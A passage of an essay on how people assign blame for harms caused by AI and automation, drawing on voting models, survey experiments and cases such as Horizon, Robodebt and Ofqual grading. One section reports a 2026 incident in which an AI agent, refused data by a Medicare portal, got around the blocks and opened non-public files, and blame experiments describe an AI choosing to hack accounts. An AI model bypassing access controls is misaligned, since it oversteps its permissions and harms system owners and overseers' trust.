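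Under the model, the finding that governors in oil states lose office when the oil price falls does not by itself show that voters are irrational, because a slump may reveal which governors managed their states well. A football defeat, by contrast, carries no information about the governor. To tell sensible voters from confused ones, a researcher would need to know how voters rated both candidates before the shock and whether the shock made competence matter more or less.

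Those earlier ratings can even reverse the effect. A shock that reveals a lot tends to hurt a government that voters had thought better than the opposition, and it can help one they had thought worse win re-election. If voters start by giving both a probability of 0.5, as in the AI example, then in Ashworth and colleagues' model the shock doesn't change how often incumbents win on average, but it still helps voters choose which ones to keep.

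There is some evidence that voters consider what officials did. Gasper and Reeves, in *Make It Rain?*, studied county results in American elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished governors and presidents for severe weather damage, but they reacted far more strongly to how officials responded to it. Ashworth and colleagues caution that such results do not prove voters rational, for the same reason that punishing officials for bad luck does not prove voters irrational.

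### Good governments removed and gestures rewarded

Even in the favourable case, voters remove 10 competent governments along with 30 incompetent ones. Voters cannot avoid this with the information they have, and the losses add up if AI keeps causing shocks. A competent government with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each election has a 41 per cent chance of surviving four in a row. If a policy on AI takes 15 years to work, the government that starts it will probably lose office first, and an incompetent successor may abandon it.

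Punishing politicians for results also encourages them to do things voters can see. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* found that voters rewarded disaster relief but not prevention. Ashworth and colleagues note that even rational voters may behave this way. A government worried about AI might announce a large retraining scheme just before an election, whether or not there were jobs to retrain for.

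The economists Maskin and Tirole describe a further danger in *The Politician and the Judge*. Having to win re-election can discipline officials, but it can also lead them to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. Suppose a minister knows that software is causing the loss of office jobs, but most voters blame foreign workers. Cutting visas may save her seat, so the need to win re-election would push her to harm immigrants and do nothing about the software.

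How confused voters are doesn't determine how much harm they do. In a 2017 summary for the journal that published their article, Ashworth and colleagues cite several studies showing that irrational voters need not make democratic government work worse. Ferejohn's model gives one reason this is possible, because the voter in it gets politicians to make an effort even though he doesn't understand what they do.

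### Companies that had little choice

The moral argument assumes that whoever bought the software could have done otherwise. A company may reply that its competitors left it no choice.

Suppose two insurers each employ 1,000 clerks, and new software lets either of them handle the same claims with 600. The first insurer buys it and dismisses 400 people. Angry customers move to the second insurer, which buys the same software to keep its prices down. The first goes out of business. The second now has twice as many claims and employs 1,200 clerks to handle them. The two companies would have employed the same total if the customers had stayed, so switching insurers saved no jobs.

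This is much like the last row of the table. If every insurer would have bought the software, customers can't learn anything from the purchase about the insurer they are angry with, and they have no reason to expect better from its rival.

Competition rarely determines every decision a company makes, though. It may force an insurer to buy the software but leave it free to decide how much notice to give workers, whether to retrain them and whether a customer can ask a human to review a rejected claim. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its 45 redundancies after its union objected, so it evidently had some choice about those jobs. Blame can affect decisions like these, even if it cannot stop the technology from spreading.

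A rule that binds every competitor can do more. If the law requires all insurers to offer human review, none of them loses customers to a cheaper rival by offering it. California's law similarly bars every company sued there from using the excuse that its AI acted alone. The reply about competition is therefore a reason to put some of the blame on governments, which can make such rules. But governments also compete with one another, so they may have a similar excuse.

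### Why none of this justifies blaming immigrants

None of these arguments supports blaming immigrants for losses that AI caused. As a group, immigrants did not decide to build, buy or permit the technology, and they have no power to withdraw it. A voter cannot judge from their presence whether her government handled the shock well. Deporting them would not give a minister or a chief executive any reason to make better decisions about AI.

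An immigrant who runs an AI company is responsible for what the company does, like any other chief executive, but that is no reason to blame a nurse or a fruit picker from the same country.

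## Whether knowing the true cause changes whom people blame

If people resent immigrants because they wrongly believe immigrants took their jobs, learning the truth should make them less hostile. This information should matter less to people who already know that a machine took the job but want fewer immigrants anyway.

Accurate information could also increase hostility to foreigners. Someone who has never worried about machines may learn that they threaten her job and want the government to protect whatever work remains, and cutting immigration is a familiar way to do that. Misattribution predicts that accurate information will reduce hostility, while substitution predicts that it will have little effect or increase it.

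Experiments so far tend to support substitution, but the evidence is limited because most of them measured which policies people wanted rather than whom they blamed.

### Telling people about automation

Zhang tested this in three experiments published in 2019. Axios reports that in each one, people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard quotes her as writing that greater awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it either.

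Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, notes that Zhang's information corrected people's views of the threat to American jobs. They accepted the information but still wanted the same policies.

This is evidence against misattribution but doesn't rule it out, because Zhang told people about jobs they might lose in the future. Someone can accept that robots will take many jobs over the next decade and still believe that imports closed their factory in the past decade. Mutz gave people explanations for job losses that had already happened, which did affect their support for trade.

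An average effect of zero can also occur when information moves people's views in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about automation's likely effects on jobs. Most respondents had seen digital technology as a major threat to employment, and the information made them less worried. It also changed which policies they wanted, but in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand.

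Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, found a split of this kind between the American parties. Among respondents given direct cues that technology was displacing workers, Republicans became more likely to want tighter limits on immigration, and Democrats became more likely to want higher tariffs. Both groups remained reluctant to restrict the technology.

Wu's earlier explanation was that workers don't recognise automation as the source of their insecurity. That can't explain these results, because these respondents had just read about automation. She now argues that people see technology as desirable, so instead of opposing it, they try to protect workers with policies against groups they already dislike. Wu describes this substitution as blaming those groups, but a Democrat who asks for a tariff after reading about robots may just think it would save some jobs, without holding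 foreign workers responsible.

According to Ladreit's summary of the same experiment, the cues had no average effect across all respondents on support for trade or immigration restrictions, but they increased demand for limits on companies' use of new technology. Most people may still have opposed such limits.

### People who had lost a job to a machine

The main evidence on the other side comes from Ladreit's own experiment. In August and September 2022 she surveyed 2,977 Americans, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population in age, gender, race, income, education and region. Each person read a short news article about a fictional food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workers.

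A third of the respondents read a version of the article that gave no reason beyond "restructuring". Another third read that machines would take over part of the production. The rest read the automation version after learning that the World Bank ranked the American government among the most effective in the world.

On average, knowing that machines were responsible did not detectably change people's support for tariffs and immigration limits, a combined measure of which fell by 0.03 standard deviations. People did not become more critical of firms either. In the group given no reason, 35.7 per cent thought firms were justified in replacing people with machines that do better work for less money, and the automation article raised that share by about four percentage points. The article also made people gloomier about technology's effect on American workers in general, but not about its effect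 on their own jobs.

Ladreit then looked separately at people who said they had lost a job to a machine, robot or computer program and at people who said they had lost one to a cheaper worker abroad. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more each group supported each policy than other respondents who had read the same article.

| Article | Lost a job to a machine: limit immigration | Lost a job to a machine: raise tariffs | Lost a job to a foreign worker: limit immigration | Lost a job to a foreign worker: raise tariffs |
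|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 0.42 (significant) | 0.27 | 0.25 (significant) | 0.28 (significant) |
| Automation | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 (significant) | 0.04 |
| Effective government, then automation | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

When people did not know why the company was cutting jobs, those who had lost a job to a machine supported limiting immigration much more than others did. The difference was smaller when they knew the reason. Ladreit concludes that mistaken beliefs about the cause partly explain why hostility to trade and immigration has risen where robots have spread.

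These figures don't fully support the conclusion. The people in the first two columns had correctly said that a machine took their job, but they may have misread the article. If a company cuts thousands of jobs and won't say why, they might assume that it is moving abroad, and the automation article ruled that out. If so, the experiment shows what people assume about other people's layoffs when no cause is given. That is still relevant to AI, since most people will hear about far more layoffs than they experience.

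The fall in the immigration figure from 0.42 to 0.16 could also be due to chance. A difference can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups don't reliably differ. Ladreit did not report a test of the drop, but her tables allow a rough one. The standard errors, which measure how uncertain each figure is, are about 0.12 and 0.13. The standard error of the drop is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.18. The drop of 0.26 is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

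People who had lost a job to a foreign worker supported tariffs and limits on immigration more than others did. Reading that machines were to blame for the layoffs nearly eliminated the difference on tariffs but did not change their support for limiting immigration. Both differences faded only in the group that had also read about the government's effectiveness. Nobody has a good explanation for why praise for the government would matter here, and with so many small subgroups, some odd results are likely.

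### One closure with several possible causes

Other researchers have described the same job losses and varied only the cause. In June and July 2018, Rodrik and Di Tella (2019), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, surveyed Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 5,685 responses. Respondents read one version of a news article in which a clothing factory was about to close because of falling demand, labour-saving technology, bad management or a move to another country. A comparison group read about changes at the factory that involved no job losses. Everyone then chose whether the government should do nothing, give the workers financial help or restrict imports.

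Demand for import restrictions rose by between 20 and 200 per cent, depending on why the factory closed. If 10 people in 100 wanted restrictions at first, between 12 and 30 would want them afterwards. Demand for financial help rose by 10 per cent at most. More people wanted to restrict imports even when technology had closed the factory and imports had nothing to do with it.

The increase was two to three times as large when the company moved production abroad. Changing the destination from France to Cambodia added six percentage points. When managers' mistakes were the cause, people wanted more help for the workers but hardly any more protection from imports. Rodrik and Di Tella think people didn't want to reward bad managers by protecting their company.

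This looks like a mixture of misattribution and substitution. Suppose a town believes its factory moved to Cambodia, then learns that technology closed it. If residents respond as these Americans did, the correction would remove at least half of the extra demand for import restrictions. The rest would remain even though residents knew the true cause.

But that remainder may be smaller than the survey suggests, because respondents could not choose to restrict the technology. Someone who wanted to save the factory, and not just compensate its workers, could only choose to restrict imports.

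An experiment in Spain in November and December 2018 avoided this problem. Researchers asked 3,100 working-age people to imagine a company that dismissed almost all its workers and moved production to another region of Spain, to Portugal or to China. At the new site, the company would either hire people or use only robots. Respondents said whether the government should compensate the workers, retrain them or stop the company from making the change.

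When the company hired new workers elsewhere in Spain, 48 per cent wanted the government to prevent the move. That rose to 55 per cent when it hired Portuguese workers and 57 per cent when it hired Chinese workers. But when robots did the work, opposition was not reliably higher than when Spaniards did it, even if the robots were in China. People seem to have objected more to foreigners getting the jobs than to the jobs leaving the country. The cause made no clear difference to support for compensation or retraining, and both were more popular than preventing the move.

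In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) also varied the nationality of the technology. American respondents read that either machines or workers elsewhere had replaced the staff at a car plant, and that the replacement was either American or foreign. They rated their support for financial help for the laid-off workers and for a measure against the cause, such as a tariff or limits on automation.

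Americans put more weight on financial help when an American firm had supplied the machines, and more on tariffs when the jobs went abroad. When foreign firms had supplied the machines, people shifted from financial help towards restrictions. Their tolerance of automation therefore depended partly on where the machines came from. This fits Chaudoin and Mangini's argument that economic nationalists want to protect an industry in which their country leads.

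By the same reasoning, an American who would not restrict Californian software might want to restrict Chinese software that did the same work. People in countries that buy most of their AI from abroad might also be more willing than Americans to turn against it, since restrictions would hurt their own firms less.

### Experiments with generative AI

Most of these experiments were about factory robots, and people may see AI differently when it writes reports or answers customers. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues) compared generative AI with offshoring in a conjoint study of 6,000 Americans and Canadians.

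In a typical conjoint study, people compare two descriptions that differ in several features and choose the one they prefer. The features vary at random, so researchers can calculate how much each one affects the choice. Suppose people choose between two economic changes, each of which might involve AI or offshoring, raise or lower prices, and create or destroy jobs. If they pick changes involving AI 54 per cent of the time and changes involving offshoring 46 per cent, AI has an advantage of eight points. Differences in jobs and prices can't explain this advantage, because random variation evens them out across the two groups.

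Magistro and colleagues found that people favoured AI over offshoring. Democrats did so most strongly, while support among Republicans and Canadians varied more. Respondents were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in employment. This suggests that people who know AI caused job losses wouldn't necessarily be as angry as if the work had gone abroad, especially if AI also lowered prices.

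In November 2023, other researchers asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians what governments should do if AI caused mass layoffs, according to an article that Vandenbroeck reposted. Most respondents favoured retraining and a stronger safety net, but many also supported new barriers to trade and immigration. Since the question was about layoffs caused by AI, their support for those barriers is hard to explain by ignorance of the cause. It could still reflect views they already held.

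Warnings that AI will arrive soon seem to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang in which people read forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses or how much they supported measures such as retraining.

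Using AI may change people's views more than reading about it does. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age British adults used generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology more, but they were also more supportive of progressive social policies. This does not fit easily with the usual theory, summarised in the University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), that people want more government help when they feel that technology threatens their jobs. It also means that a change in the policies people want need not reflect fear or blame.

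Wu's explanation for substitution depends on people liking technology too much to restrict it. Now that many Americans dislike AI, those who learn that they lost their jobs to it may be more willing to demand limits on AI itself. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They looked at people's opinions and at whether they signed petitions.

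### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Suppose 10 per cent of people want import restrictions when nobody has lost a job, and 14 per cent want them after layoffs, whether the layoffs are unexplained or caused by machines. Rodrik and Di Tella, whose comparison group read about no job losses, would find an increase of four percentage points. Ladreit, whose comparison group read about unexplained layoffs, would find no increase. The two results would be consistent, because the layoffs raised support for import restrictions and knowing that machines caused them did not raise it further.

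The samples differed too. Rodrik and Di Tella's respondents were 37 years old on average, and about a third had no college degree. In the American sample of the World Values Survey, the average age was 46.5 and nearly two-thirds had no college degree. Rodrik and Di Tella expected a sample like theirs to be somewhat less protectionist than the country as a whole. Ladreit's respondents were closer to the general population, and the Spanish researchers left out people over 64. None of these samples consisted of people who had lost their jobs, who are the most likely to be angry.

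Nearly all the losses were hypothetical as well. Ladreit's respondents typically spent about seven minutes on the whole survey, much of it answering questions about themselves. Reading about an invented company for a minute or two is unlikely to change a view of immigration that someone has held for 20 years. A person who loses her own job has months to think about why, and other people will offer her explanations. Experiments on how news stories frame job losses address some of this difference.

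Party loyalty also affects how people respond to the same information. In Rodrik and Di Tella's survey, Trump supporters were almost twice as protectionist as Clinton supporters overall, but Clinton supporters who read that the factory was moving abroad became as protectionist as Trump supporters normally were. Emphasising poor working conditions in the other country increased demand for protection among Clinton supporters but not among Trump supporters.

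Information about a person's own risk can have a similar partisan effect. In the American experiments in *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022), Republicans who learned how exposed their jobs were to technology became slightly more supportive of Republican candidates, whether their exposure was high or low. If they had been responding to the danger to their jobs, those who learned they were fairly safe should have reacted differently.

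The biggest difficulty is that support for a policy measures blame only indirectly. People can want lower immigration because of housing costs, or higher taxes on companies because they want better schools. Ladreit came closer than most to measuring blame by asking who should be responsible for dealing with the harm to the laid-off workers. Among people who read no reason for the layoffs, 84 per cent said firms and more than 70 per cent said the government. Reading about automation barely changed the answers. But the question was about who should remedy the harm, and people may have chosen the government because it has money, not because they thought it was at fault.

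### A test with the same workers

Researchers could separate misattribution from substitution only by following people who had lost jobs for a known reason. They could start with several hundred former employees of companies whose records show that software took over the work. In a first survey, each person would say what caused the job loss, who was to blame, and what the government should do. The answers offered for the last question would need to include limits on software as well as on imports and immigration, so that people who wanted to restrain AI could say so.

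Half the participants, chosen at random, would then see the evidence about their own job. The other half would read something unrelated, to show how much people's answers change without the evidence. Everyone would answer the same questions again soon afterwards, and once more some months later to check whether any effect lasted.

Suppose 100 of these workers see the evidence. Beforehand, 60 believe foreigners took their jobs, blame foreigners for it and want restrictions on foreigners. The table shows four simple results that could follow, assuming the other half's views don't change after the unrelated reading.

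| After seeing the evidence | Believe foreigners took their jobs | Blame foreigners | Want restrictions on foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misattribution explains the hostility | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Substitution explains the demand for restrictions | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Blame does not depend on the belief | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Workers reject the evidence | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A researcher who asked only about restrictions would get 60 in each of the last three rows and could not tell them apart. Zhang's result has a milder form of this problem. Her respondents changed their view of the threat from automation, which makes outright disbelief less likely, but their unchanged views on policy could fit either the second row or the third.

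*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, uses part of this design. It tests whether correcting people's beliefs about the risk of automation to their own jobs changes their economic anxiety and the policies they support. It studies jobs that people might lose, so it can't show whether people who have already lost a job know why.

Real workers would fall into different rows. Some would change their minds about the cause and stop demanding restrictions, while others might learn that they lost their jobs to software and demand restrictions for the first time. If 15 people did each, the total wanting restrictions would stay at 60, and the evidence would seem to have had no effect. Researchers would therefore need to survey the same workers before and after they see the evidence, and compare each worker's answers.

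## Whether findings about lost jobs apply to lost control over decisions

Almost all the evidence so far concerns jobs. A layoff happens to a particular person on a particular day, and the employer tells them about it. Even a worker who is wrong about the reason knows that it happened and whom to ask. People can lose control over decisions without noticing a particular event or knowing whom to ask. Their incomes may also be rising, as in relative disempowerment, so they may not think they are worse off.

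Suppose a city council receives 1,000 applications for housing a year and buys software that recommends a decision on each one. In the first year, officials overrule the software 15 per cent of the time. But they have to explain in writing each time they overrule it, and the council gives them less time for each case as the software improves. Five years later they overrule it 1 per cent of the time, although no councillor ever voted to let software decide who gets a home.

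Now suppose the software also leads to 200 applicants being refused, but 50 of them would have got a home from the officials, and 50 people whom the officials would have refused get one instead. The council's statistics look normal because the refusal rate hasn't changed. Each refused applicant has a one in four chance of having been refused because of the software, and no way to find out. All 1,000 applicants have also lost the chance to persuade an official, although the 800 who got homes have little reason to complain.

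A voter in that city whose pay is rising may reward the government while she is losing her say in decisions. The survey experiments on factory closures don't cover her situation, because nothing has closed. Some better evidence comes from cases in which software shaped official decisions for years and courts or inquiries later established who had known what.

### The British Post Office

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run its branches, soon found that the system showed more money than they had in the till. The Post Office trusted the system and blamed the sub-postmasters. About 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Others lost money. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1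 Rapid Read* (2025) describes some people who were held responsible for a small amount and others who went to prison.

Many sub-postmasters didn't know the same thing was happening elsewhere, and some told the inquiry that helpline staff had said nobody else was having trouble. Some covered the shortfalls with their savings, and others suspected their own employees. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

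The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and a former sub-postmaster, Alan Bates, organised others into a campaign. More than 500 of them sued the Post Office. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that bugs in the Horizon software could cause shortfalls, which made the Post Office and Fujitsu the obvious targets of blame. Most of the public took notice only four years later, when a television drama made people angry about the software. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* credits the drama, which more than 10 million people watched in the first week of January 2024, with drawing this attention. The police opened a national investigation that May.

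The blame then moved from organisations to individuals. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, found that Fujitsu employees knew about the defects and that Post Office officials should have known, according to City AM. By May 2026 detectives had interviewed 13 of their 53 "people of interest" under caution, Computer Weekly reports in *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, said "lots of people made choices over two decades" that caused the harm.

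Even so, Williams's first volume, which covers the victims' suffering and their compensation, was still the latest on the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website in July 2026. Who should pay was also unsettled. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute to the £2 billion cost of compensation but had not yet paid anything, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

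### Benefit debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in 2015, used yearly tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although her benefits depended on what she had earned in each one. Suppose she earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was $26,000, which the scheme counted as $1,000 a fortnight. It then treated her as having failed to report $13,000 in income while she was on benefits, even though she had truthfully reported earning nothing.

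The government blamed the recipients first. It expected them to disprove the debts, and in December 2016 the responsible minister warned on television that people who owed money might end up in prison. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that this use of averages was unlawful, but such rulings were not public, and the government neither appealed nor stopped the practice. The scheme was still running when the government won an election in May 2019. That November, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

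A new government took office in 2022 and appointed a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of inquiry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned of the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began. It called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and criticised ministers and senior officials by name. Any recipient with old payslips could already have checked the arithmetic, so the commission mainly added evidence of what officials had known about the law.

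In the Netherlands, an out-group was under suspicion from the start. Dutch television reported in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were cheating the benefits system, and politicians demanded tougher checks. The tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, was already making parents repay a whole year's money over small paperwork mistakes. It also used a risk model to help choose whose claims to examine, and one of the model's inputs was whether a parent had Dutch nationality. Tens of thousands of parents, many from migrant families, fell into debt, and officials treated many of the parents as fraudsters.

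Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, working from internal documents, helped shift the blame to the tax authority. Two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the families also pressed the case against it. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's inquiry report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing such a strict law and judges for upholding it. The risk model affected which parents were scrutinised, but the law caused much of the harm that followed.

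The government resigned in January 2021. Two months later the party of the prime minister, Mark Rutte, gained a seat in the general election, and he stayed in office. The pandemic dominated the campaign, so the result doesn't mean voters had forgiven him. But it shows that a government can survive after an official inquiry has traced a serious harm to it, which counts somewhat against the view that voters readily punish whoever is in power.

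### Exam grades in England

In 2020, English pupils found out within days what had gone wrong with their A-level grades. The pandemic had closed schools, so there were no A-level exams, which normally decide university places. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a statistical model to bring each school's results into line with its earlier results. If the model gave a school only one top grade in chemistry, the pupil ranked second could not get one, whatever grade her teachers had submitted.

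The results came out on 13 August, and almost 40 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Pupils blamed the algorithm and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, and some protested outside his department. On 17 August the government switched to the teachers' grades wherever those were higher.

The argument over blame continued after the algorithm was dropped. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, removed the department's most senior civil servant, but Williamson kept his job for another year. Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. This was misleading, because ministers had asked Ofqual to keep grades close to those of earlier years, and the model did so. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in a 2021 review that any model would have had great difficulty winning public confidence.

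Pupils already knew that software had affected their grades because the government had announced it months before, and they could compare the result with their teachers' assessments. The council's housing applicants have had no such announcement and have no second opinion to compare with the decision.

### An AI agent on a Medicare portal

These four systems were much simpler than today's AI, and they harmed people who could show a court or a reporter what had happened to them. A 2026 case involved a much more capable system and had hardly any direct victims.

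In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, was looking up Australian medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, refused the agent some information, and that the agent then got around the blocks and opened non-public files. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

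The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in September. He described the agent almost as a person, saying it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", but he directed his complaint at the company. OpenAI had known about the breach since August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how concerned Australia was. Some commentators went further, judging by the headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

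In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing an AI system as if it were a person draws blame away from its makers. In their experiment, 815 Americans ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms, before and after reading articles about AI. Human-like wording in the articles made little or no difference to their views. The experiment covered a single sitting, though, and people may hear such language for years.

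The government also drew criticism. In *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, Jha (2026) asked who was responsible for keeping government systems secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reported that the portal was old and that analysts thought the government had been slow to keep up with AI. Rebecca Johnson, who evaluates AI at the University of Sydney, told the newspaper that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models.

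OpenAI received most of the criticism at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Jo Briskey, the chair, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to attend. Kwon called the breach accidental and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

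Emails and text messages released in November showed delays in the Australian government as well. The agency that runs Medicare overlooked OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another week, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

So politicians and experts can be angry about an AI system that breaks a rule even when it costs nobody any money, and they can direct that anger at the company responsible. It is less clear whether the wider public reacted the same way. The Straits Times cites a poll in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, but the poll dates from August, before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of the breach. Everyone in the argument was also relying on OpenAI's word that its agent had been there at all, and they would have had nothing to argue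 about if the visit had stayed secret.

### Experiments on blaming AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, the psychologists Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people divide blame when they do know that an AI system acted. British and American participants read a short story in which somebody loses money because of a hacked bank account. In the first of five experiments, with 50 participants, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI chooses to do it by hacking accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame and the user's separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the AI 78.4 and the user 45.

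Carro and Lagnado then changed who chose what, with about 50 to 80 people reading each version.

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the hacking and the AI does it | 47 | 87 |
| The person asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the person does it | 57 | 87 |
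| The AI asks for money and the person chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

People heavily blamed any human who knowingly chose to do wrong. They also judged humans more harshly than machines for the same choice, giving a rating of 94 to a person who decided to hack and 74 to an AI that did.

Robodebt and the exam grades resemble the top row, because officials chose the method and the software applied it. If people reason about public decisions as these participants did, that helps explain why anger eventually reached ministers and officials, but it also suggests that officials could escape some blame by leaving more of the choice to AI. The user's score fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the means, and barely changed further when the AI also chose the goal.

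People may still blame the company that makes the AI. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants held the developer largely responsible for causing the loss and blamed the user less, while their judgements of the AI barely changed. They also blamed the user less when the AI's parts were described. When the AI that chose hacking consisted of a language model and a separate tool that acted on its instructions, the user's score fell from 50 to 28. Somebody who explains in detail how an automated decision was made may therefore reduce the blame on the person who asked for it, even without meaning to.

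Nobody can sue an AI, so any fault that people would like to assign to it has to go to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a mock-jury experiment to study who receives it. Each of their 199 American participants judged two of four incidents, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and the deletion of a company's data. Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the 100 per cent again among the other three.

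Thirty-six per cent of participants had assigned the AI some fault for at least one accident. Three of them at first gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, but they disagreed about what to do with the AI's 15 per cent.

| | Victim (%) | Company (%) | User (%) | AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three people | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, one person | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
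| Second answer, another person | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, the remaining person | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The participant who ended with 55 per cent for the company moved all of the AI's fault to it. The one who ended with 47 per cent kept the other parties' shares in roughly the same proportions as before. The last participant more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's.

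Nguyen and colleagues call it leakage when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user. Fault leaked in 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI if the company should have taken all of it, but in only 27 per cent if the parties should have shared it in proportion. The lower figure seems to me the better guide to bias, because someone who keeps the proportions the same has not turned against the victim. Even that figure is uncertain, because the study had no group that answered the same question twice, so some of the changes may have come from people reconsidering.

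The result is still a warning for cases like Horizon, where the sub-postmasters both used the software and were harmed by it. If people feel that a system is at fault but cannot hold it responsible, some of them will blame whoever was closest to it.

Like the layoff experiments, these studies used invented stories, and their online samples were small. Hacking is also plainly wrong, whereas officials break no rule when they gradually stop overruling software. The biggest problem is that the researchers told participants exactly what the AI and each person had done. Housing applicants in the council example don't know that software chose between them, so they can't divide the blame in this way.

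### What makes a cause traceable

The truth took much longer to come out in some of the official cases than in others. The Dutch dates below are for the best-known group, several hundred families who had used one childminding agency in Eindhoven.

| Case | When it began | When those responsible, or a court, acknowledged the problem | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days |
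| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2019 | About 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 | 2019 | About 5 years |
| Horizon | 1999 | December 2019 | About 20 years |

An independent record seems to have helped people dispute a system's results. Pupils could compare their results with their teachers' grades, and Australians on benefits could look for old payslips. Sub-postmasters had little evidence to dispute Horizon's figures, because the faulty system also kept the record of what they owed.

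It also mattered whether the people affected could find one another. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their grades on the same morning and could see that others were affected too. But letters about debts went to one household at a time, and the people who received them could easily believe the mistake was their own. Campaigners spent years collecting these cases before a court or a newspaper could see the pattern.

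In all five cases there was also a written record, such as a legal opinion, a bug report or a security log. Courts and inquiries could demand these records because a particular organisation had made the decision. A gradual handover may leave no such record, since nobody decides to hand control over.

Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. They probably also make tracing a cause look easier than it is, because the table could only include cases that someone exposed.

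In the council example, officials could recover the missing comparison by deciding 100 of the applications themselves each year without seeing the software's recommendations. The officials and the software would each refuse about 20, so the differences would show only if someone compared the decisions one by one. They would disagree on about 10 applications, and in 5 of those only the software would have refused the applicant. The council would have to start this while it still had officials who knew how to do the work.

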